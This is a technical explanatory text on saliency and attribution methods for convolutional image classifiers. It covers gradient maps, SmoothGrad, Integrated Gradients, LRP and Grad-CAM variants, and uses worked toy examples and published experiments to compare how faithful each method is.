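Simonyan and colleagues run the image through the network, choose a class $c$ and backpropagate its score $S_c$. Each pixel of a colour image then has three gradients, one per colour, and the heat map keeps the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|,$$

where $x_{ijk}$ is the value of colour $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

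Simonyan and colleagues warned that a gradient heat map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. For the localisation contest, they took the top 5% of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and used a segmentation program to extend the region to similar colours. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learnt only from image labels, without any marked positions.

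Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that gradient maps do not directly measure a region's causal effect on the output. They propose a rival method that masks regions and records the score. Their objection doesn't apply to very small changes to the image, but people usually read the map as predicting what would happen if a whole region were removed.

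### Noise, and SmoothGrad

A plain gradient map of a photograph tends to look like a cloud of specks. One reason is that training rewards the right score and puts no constraint on how smoothly the score varies between images. Suppose that a score depends on a single pixel $x$, between 0 and 1, as

$$S(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(1000x).$$

The ripple is far too small to see in a plot of the score, but the slope is $1 + \cos(1000x)$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Two neighbouring pixels with the same role and almost the same brightness can therefore have very different gradients. In a network with ReLUs, the ripples have corners instead of curves, because the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off and then jumps. Max pooling makes the map even more speckled, because each window passes its whole gradient to the position that held the maximum and nothing to the others.

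Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad in 2017 as a remedy. It adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this $N$ times and averages the results:

$$M_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M(x + \epsilon_n).$$

The noise $\epsilon_n$ is Gaussian. *Saliency Maps* recommends a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little gain from more than about 50 copies. In the example above, noise of 0.1 spans many ripples, so the average of 50 slopes is typically within about 0.1 of the underlying slope of 1.

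*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines SmoothGrad as the expected gradient under the noise, which the average approaches as $N$ grows. This is also the exact gradient of a blurred score, in which each image's score is replaced by the average score of its noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes. The difference doesn't matter if the ripples have no bearing on the classification, but if the network reacts to very fine patterns, SmoothGrad can hide this.

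In an example from Molnar's chapter, VGG-16 classified an octopus on the sea floor as an eel, with a probability of 70%. The plain gradient map was close to illegible, while SmoothGrad mostly highlighted the animal. The SmoothGrad map is easier to read, but it is hard to judge whether it is more accurate because nobody knows which pixels the network used.

### Saturation, and gradient times input

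In the two-patch example, BOTH computes $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$ and EITHER computes $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. When each patch contains a full stripe, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and both networks output 1. The gradient is (1, 1) for BOTH but (0, 0) for EITHER. The heat map for EITHER is blank because slightly weakening one stripe doesn't change the output, even though removing both stripes would reduce it to 0. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when there is so much evidence that the score has levelled off and its gradient vanishes.

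SmoothGrad doesn't solve this. With a noise level of 0.2, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ in a noisy copy has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. The sum falls below 1, where the gradient of EITHER is 1, in about one copy in 5,000, so the expected map is about (0.0002, 0.0002).

Another simple method multiplies each gradient by the input value:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

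Multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum and each product of weight and input is exactly what that input adds to the score. For a network with ReLUs, the products of gradient and input needn't add up to anything useful. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ they are (0, 0) for EITHER and (1, 1) for BOTH, with totals of 0 and 2. Completeness would require a total of 1 in each case, because both networks' outputs rise from 0 to 1 between the image without stripes and the image with two.

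Biases account for the difference. Near a given image, a ReLU network is a linear function with a constant term,

$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + b,$$

where $b$ collects the effect of all the biases. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ it is 1 for EITHER and −1 for BOTH. Gradient times input leaves $b$ out, so it would be complete only in a network without biases. The multiplication also copies some of the photograph's own light and shade into the heat map, which can make the map look more sensible than the gradients deserve.

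### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid saturation by following the score all the way up from a baseline. The baseline $x'$ is an image that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one. They blend it gradually into the real image $x$, compute the gradient at each stage, and multiply the average gradient of each input by the amount that input changes:

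$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the two-patch example with a baseline of (0, 0), the blended image at stage $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The output of EITHER rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and then stays at 1, so each patch has a gradient of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages 0.5. In BOTH, each patch has a gradient of 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which also averages 0.5. The map for EITHER no longer misses the stripes, but the method gives the same map, (0.5, 0.5), for both networks.

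The attributions add up to 1 here, and completeness holds in general. By the chain rule, the rate at which the score changes along the path is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions.

A computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. With ten steps, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, EITHER has a gradient of 1 at only the first four. (At 0.5 the input to its ReLU is zero, and software usually takes the slope there to be 0.) Each patch gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8. With 100 steps the total is 0.98. The correct total is known from the scores, so Sundararajan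 and colleagues recommend checking the sum against it and adding steps if necessary.

The sign of an attribution can also be informative. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. They were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside, which Sundararajan and colleagues take to mean that the network relies on the boundary.

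### Do the axioms single out one method?

*Axiomatic Attribution* justifies its method with axioms because tests on real images could not distinguish a bad heat map from a bad network. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if an image and a baseline differ in a single input and have different scores, that input gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom because it can be zero where the score has saturated. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. A third, symmetry, requires equal attributions for inputs that are interchangeable in the network and have equal values in both the image and the baseline.

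The straight path from baseline to image matters for symmetry. Suppose we first raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then $x_2$. The left patch gets all the credit in EITHER, where the score rises only during the first stage, and the right patch gets it all in BOTH, where the score rises only during the second. Every such path gives complete attributions, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight one always preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path, and its generalisation keeps the other axioms but may give up symmetry.

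*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as still the most widely used path method. The theory behind it has needed some repair, however:

- Sundararajan and colleagues present path methods as the only ones that satisfy completeness and three other axioms. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the theorem so that it also allows averages over several paths, and such an average can preserve symmetry too.
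- They also wrote that completeness implies sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that this holds only for some methods, including Integrated Gradients. On a path that moves an input away and back again, for instance, inputs that end up unchanged can still get some of the credit.
- *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the gradient may not exist along the path if the network contains ReLU or max operations. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are tied at every point. A max-pooling layer usually sends the whole gradient to one of them, so one patch gets 1 and the other 0, although they are interchangeable.

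The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients also discusses the Shapley–Shubik method, an alternative from the theory of cost sharing that averages over paths. It switches inputs from their baseline value to their real value one at a time and averages the effect of each over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path. Shapley–Shubik gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". That seems right, so the axioms narrow the choice of method without settling it.

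### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, a pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets zero attribution. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, a black baseline gives the cat's black pixels none, however much the network depends on them, and the attribution goes to the snow and the paler parts of the cat. With a white baseline, the snow gets none. Both maps are complete, but the attributions in the first add up to the rise in the score from a black image, and those in the second to the rise from a white one.

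The two-patch networks react just as strongly to the baseline. If it contains both stripes at half strength, (0.5, 0.5), EITHER already outputs 1 there, so there is no rise to divide and its map is blank. BOTH outputs 0 there and 1 for the full image, so its map remains (0.5, 0.5). The results so far, for $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, are:

| Method | EITHER | BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
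| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | (0.0002, 0.0002) | (0.9998, 0.9998) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. They explain that a low score isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. They consider a black image and an image of random noise both suitable, though black may give cleaner edges. Suitable baselines still produce different maps, so the user has to choose between them.

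*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) showed that a heat map can depend on how pixel values are stored. The paper compared two networks for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The second network's first-layer biases compensated for the shift, so the two networks had identical predictions and plain gradients, but gradient times input gave different maps. The same happens in BOTH if we subtract 1 from each input and raise the bias by 2. The network still outputs 1 for two full stripes and its gradient is still (1, 1), but the inputs are now (0, 0), so gradient times input falls from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

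Integrated Gradients also changed when the baseline was the number zero, which stands for white in the second encoding, but stayed the same when the baseline was a black image. So the instability comes from treating zero as "absent" without checking what it stands for, and it is easy to avoid for Integrated Gradients.

### Changing how the signal passes a ReLU

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are attempts to get clearer maps by altering backpropagation. Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to show what pattern in an image excites a unit. They set every other unit in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. At a max-pooling layer, the value goes back to the position that held the maximum, which the network recorded during the forward pass. At a ReLU, negative values become zero. At a filter layer, the method applies the same filters flipped vertically and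 horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues noticed that this is ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's *input* was negative, while deconvolution blocks it where the *signal itself* is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks it in either case. For example:

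| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation is meant to remove units that lower the output, leaving only supporting evidence. Springenberg and colleagues needed it because their network had no max pooling, and deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for its higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with or without pooling, though Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient.

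Blocking negative signals can also remove supporting evidence. EITHER is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. With two faint stripes, $x_1 = x_2 = 0.2$, the output is 0.4 and the true gradient is (1, 1). The backward signal reaching the ReLU is −1, and multiplying it by each patch's weight of −1 turns it into +1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation set the signal to zero before that multiplication, so both give a blank map for EITHER at every input.

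### Pictures that mostly recover the image

Guided backpropagation often produces an attractive line drawing of the object. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that this drawing is largely a copy of the image. They first consider an untrained network with one filter layer and random weights, and prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class one chooses.

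The signal propagated back to a patch of the image is a sum of filters, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class. The ordinary ReLU mask keeps only the filters that responded positively to the patch, and these all resemble it slightly. In the plain gradient, about half of the connecting weights are negative, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the remaining filters add up. Their random differences average out, leaving the pattern they share, which is that of the patch. Another class has different random weights, but the average of their positive part is the same, so the result is similar.

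Small filters make this easy. For 3 by 3 colour filters, the theory requires at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. In an experiment with random weights, 64 filters gave a better picture than 70,000 units each connected to every pixel. The theory also explains why deconvolution depends on max pooling. Deconvolution has no mask for filters that responded negatively, but the recorded positions of the maxima nearly always belong to positive responses, so they have the same effect as a mask.

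The argument for trained networks is weaker. Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so Nie and colleagues describe the recovery as partial. To explain why the class makes no difference, they compare the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and find nearly identical histograms. They infer that all such units send back nearly the same picture. But similar histograms don't establish this, because rearranging a unit's weights leaves its histogram unchanged.

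Their experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. In the trained VGG-16, the distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the other two maps hardly changed.

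This evidence concerns class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution mainly for units inside the network. They had some independent support for that use, since covering the part of the image that appeared in the deconvolution picture strongly reduced the feature map's activity. In one case, the patches that most excited a feature map seemed to have nothing in common until deconvolution highlighted the grass in their backgrounds. So a deconvolution picture can give information about a feature map even if it does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

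Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the theorem to a family of methods that drop negative terms during the backward pass, under weaker assumptions about the random weights. They conclude, more favourably, that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, rather than scoring each pixel. This might make the maps useful for some purposes. But the theorem is about a random network with one hidden layer, whose map is nearly the whole image. A recognisable picture, like the edge detector's tracing of a cup, isn't by itself evidence of what a trained network uses.

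### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It treats the class score as an amount of "relevance" and hands it down through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it. If $h_j$ is the value of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to unit $k$ above it, the basic rule is

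$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i h_i w_{ik}}\,R_k.$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and received contributions of 3, 1 and −2, which add up to 2. The units below get relevances of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which still add up to 1.

For networks with only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, according to earlier proofs cited in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019). To see why, suppose that the relevance $R_k$ is unit $k$'s value times its gradient. If the unit is active, its value equals the rule's denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves $h_j$ times the sum of weights times gradients, which is unit $j$'s value times its own gradient.

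A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions. In the example above, the three units get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The maps are much cleaner, but they can depend on how the network happens to compute its output. EITHER also equals

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

for all inputs from 0 to 1. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ this is 2 − 1. The z⁺ rule ignores the −1, passes all the relevance to the first ReLU and gives each patch 0.5. In the original form of EITHER, the ReLU is at 0 and the constant supplies the whole output. If we count the bias as one more input, it takes all the relevance and each patch gets 0.

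Sundararajan and colleagues found violations of this kind in both LRP and DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, using another pair of equivalent networks. They consider this a serious flaw because training could produce either network by chance.

DeepLIFT compares the image with a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, but takes a single backward pass. It replaces each slope with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. In EITHER, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −1 at (1, 1), and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Each patch therefore gets 0.5, as it does in BOTH. In larger networks, multiplying these ratios from layer to layer doesn't generally give the right ratio for the whole network, so the result can depend on the implementation.

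### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found a more damaging problem with the z⁺ rule and many similar ones. Handing relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix, and under the z⁺ rule no entry of that matrix is negative. Take two units per layer, and let each pass 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 25% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left unit and another with all of it on the right:

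| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

The difference halves with each layer, and after ten layers the class has almost no effect on the result. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the same happens with any long product of non-negative matrices, because the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. This needn't happen if the matrices have negative entries. For example, if each unit passed 150% to the unit below and −50% to the other, the totals would be the same but the difference would double at every layer.

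The effect was clear in trained networks. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. For 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with one for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical maps. Methods with the problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomising the weights of later layers separated the methods into the same two groups. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and most versions of LRP had the problem, while the plain gradient, basic LRP and DeepLIFT did not.

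DeepLIFT also provides good evidence for the proposed cause. It lets positive and negative relevance mix as they pass backward through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, as the theory predicts.

People who use LRP have tried to repair it by using the basic rule for the final fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions for the filter layers. In VGG-16, the later layers then affect the map, but they mainly change how bright each region is, and the fine detail within a region stays the same. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the repair did not solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues accept that some uses may be unaffected. Simple local features may be enough evidence of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, for example, and the scan has no second object that could be confused with the first.

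They also suggest that the fault went unnoticed for years because standard data sets mostly have one kind of object per image, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. When a map looked unreasonable, researchers could easily blame the network.

### Class score or probability

The plain gradient does depend on the class, but it has a weakness of its own when it comes from the class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that softmax ignores any amount added to all class scores alike. If $g(x)$ is such an amount, which may vary from image to image, then

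$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of every score. For example, if $g$ is 50 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, the network classifies every image as before, but its gradient maps are likely to show a bright spot in that corner for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradients of individual class scores are "meaningless on their own".

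*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, in this way. Heat maps computed at the last filter layer from the class scores then highlighted the upper left corner for every class. Heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Someone had to tamper with that network to produce the bright corner. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly limit the part that all the class scores share, but it also gives no reason to expect a bright corner. Finding out how far the shared part distorts the maps of a normal network takes measurement, not just the mathematical argument.

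An obvious remedy is to use the gradient of the probability $P_c$ instead. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares the two choices by differentiating softmax, which gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j P_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

The gradient of $g$ appears in both terms and cancels. The formula also shows a drawback, since every other class now affects the map. A pixel can be highlighted because it lowers the score for "dog", even if it adds nothing to the score for "cat". Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of mixing. With only two classes, the probability map has the same pattern as the gradient of the difference between the two scores. It shows what favours "cat" over "dog", whereas a map of the score alone is meant to show what favours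 "cat".

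## Class activation maps

The gradient maps in the previous section give every pixel a number by following the signal back through every layer of the network. Class activation maps stop at the last feature maps, where trained networks often have detectors for objects and their parts. Each map is a weighted sum of these feature maps, with weights that depend on the class. The sum is a small grid, typically 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

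The resulting heat maps are smooth, differ clearly between classes and take little computation, but two steps can make them highlight the wrong part of the image. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, averages the gradient over the whole grid, and nearly every version enlarges the grid as if each position depended only on the pixels directly beneath it.

### CAM

Zhou and colleagues derived the original method, class activation mapping (CAM), for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Call each position of the grid a cell, let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells. The class score is a weighted sum of averages:

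$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. The class score is its average, so the map divides the score among the cells exactly. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias of the last layer to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy.)

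Suppose there are two cells and two feature maps, one that responds to fur, with values (3, 1), and one that responds to wheels, with values (0, 2). If the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the map for "cat" is (6, 0) and the score is 3. If the weights for "car" are −1 and 2, the map for "car" is (−3, 3) and the score is 0. Both classes use the same feature maps, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top of a building and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

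AlexNet and VGG don't have this ending, so Zhou and colleagues removed the networks' fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained them further on ImageNet. For most networks, the classification error rose by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's error rose more, and it needed two extra convolutional layers to recover the lost accuracy.

Average pooling may also influence what the network learns to use. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network must respond to all the distinctive parts of an object to get a high average, but one part is enough for a high maximum. They tested this by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20% of each map's peak and comparing it with the labelled object. With five guesses per image, the localisation error was 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for maximum pooling, although the two networks classified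 about equally well. If their explanation is right, CAM covers objects well partly because of how these networks were trained, and a network with different final layers might depend on less of the object.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to change the network. Their method replaces the weights of the linear layer with gradients, which exist for any differentiable output:

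1. Run the image through the network and choose a class $c$.
2. Backpropagate the class score to the last filter layer, which gives one gradient for each cell of each feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map into a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero:

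$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells, and rescale the values to between 0 and 1 for display.

Grad-CAM is fast because its backward pass covers only the layers after the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its feature maps respond to whole object parts but still preserve where those parts are. When they applied the method to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, localisation got progressively worse.

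The ReLU in step 4 removes evidence against the class, which often lies on other objects. Without it, the error in locating objects with a single guess rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. But the ReLU also prevents a Grad-CAM map from showing that a dog in the picture lowered the score for "cat". To show such evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues suggest a second map, computed with the signs of the gradients reversed.

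The rescaling in step 5 hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals, though the network now gave both classes probabilities close to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues regard this as robustness, but it also means that a map can look convincing for a class to which the network gives almost no probability. Readers therefore need to see the class's probability beside the map.

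Later methods keep the weighted sum but change the weights. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) drops negative gradients and rescales the others using second and third derivatives before averaging, which seems to help when an image contains several objects. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map into a mask, multiplies the image by the mask, and bases the weight on the network's score for the masked image. LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2021, gives every cell its own weight, equal to its gradient if that is positive and zero otherwise. HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiplies every cell by its own gradient, positive or negative, before adding up the feature maps:

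$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

### What averaging the gradient does

For example, a feature map with two cells might have activations (2, 4) and gradients (1, 0), so a small change in the second cell would not affect the score.

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
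| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM peaks on the cell that has no effect on the score. If the network ends in a linear layer with weights 1 and 0, the score is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 4 = 2$, which comes entirely from the first cell, as in the HiResCAM map. Because Grad-CAM applies a single weight to each feature map, it can only brighten or darken the whole map or flip its sign, so the strongest activation always stays the most prominent.

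Averaging the gradients can also erase evidence. If the activations at two locations are 2 and 4 and the gradients are 1 and −1, the gradients average to 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives (2, −4), which becomes (2, 0) after ReLU.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network with a single fully connected layer after its last filter layer. The score of such a network is

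$$S_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b_c,$$

where each cell of each feature map has its own weight. The gradient is that weight, so HiResCAM adds up exactly the terms that make up the score, apart from the bias. The proof doesn't extend to networks with more layers after the last filter layer, such as VGG-16, which has three. HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels, and the problems of that method can return as soon as another ReLU follows.

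The two-patch networks have such a ReLU. If we treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the two cells of a feature map, each with a full stripe, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same maps as gradient times input, which are blank for EITHER and (1, 1) for BOTH.

To see how much the averaging matters in trained networks, Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They then showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet, without naming the methods. More workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM also overlapped the outlined objects slightly better (average intersection-over-union of 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM). But in these networks HiResCAM provably reproduces the terms of the score, so it is the more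 faithful account of what the network used, even though someone choosing by eye would probably have picked Grad-CAM.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, looked for the same error in a network where part of the right answer is known in advance. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows of cells to the first fully connected layer, so nothing in those cells can affect the output.

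The top five rows of cells still depend on pixels well below them. The fifth row covers pixel rows 65 to 80, and its theoretical receptive field extends 90 pixels further, to row 170. The bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, therefore cannot affect any class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this region the dead zone. After training on ImageNet, the network was still a reasonably good classifier. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

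They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal above the boundary and another of the same kind in the dead zone. In the first set, each image joins the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. The second set consists of generated pictures of one animal on top of another. For each heat map, they divided the norm of the part in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map:

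| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Score of the masked image | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without the feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of rescaled positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
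| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximise the masked image's score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the map's norm, not of its total brightness. Because the norm contains a square root, a uniformly bright map would have 49% of its norm in the dead zone, although the zone covers only 24% of the image. EigenCAM is therefore no better than a uniform map here, while Grad-CAM's share is a little under half that of a uniform map. The images also make the error more likely, since each has an animal in the dead zone that excites the feature maps. The experiment shows that the error can occur in an accurate network, but the size of the error could be quite different on ordinary photographs.

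Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same problem even though they don't use gradients. They measure how much a whole feature map matters and then display all of it, including the cells that had no effect. LayerCAM wasn't in the experiment, but its formula gives zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it would avoid this error as HiResCAM does.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network before training. It has one layer of $V$ random filters, then ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, whose weights are zero for the lower half of the grid and random elsewhere. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

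$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert.$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image under the filter, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and the feature maps measure $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after. The bound is positive for every patch that isn't completely black. It depends only on the patch's brightness, so it is the same for a cell the network uses and an equally bright cell it can't use.

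In a random network, a feature map's Grad-CAM weight is an average of random numbers, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. The weighted sum at any cell is therefore symmetric around zero. ReLU removes the negative values, so the cell's average across such networks is positive, although in any one of them an unused cell has about an even chance of being blank.

The theorem covers only random weights, so the experiment was needed to establish what happens after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer by pointing out that most networks since ResNet end in one. But ResNets apply global average pooling before that layer, so the situation in the theorem can't arise in them.

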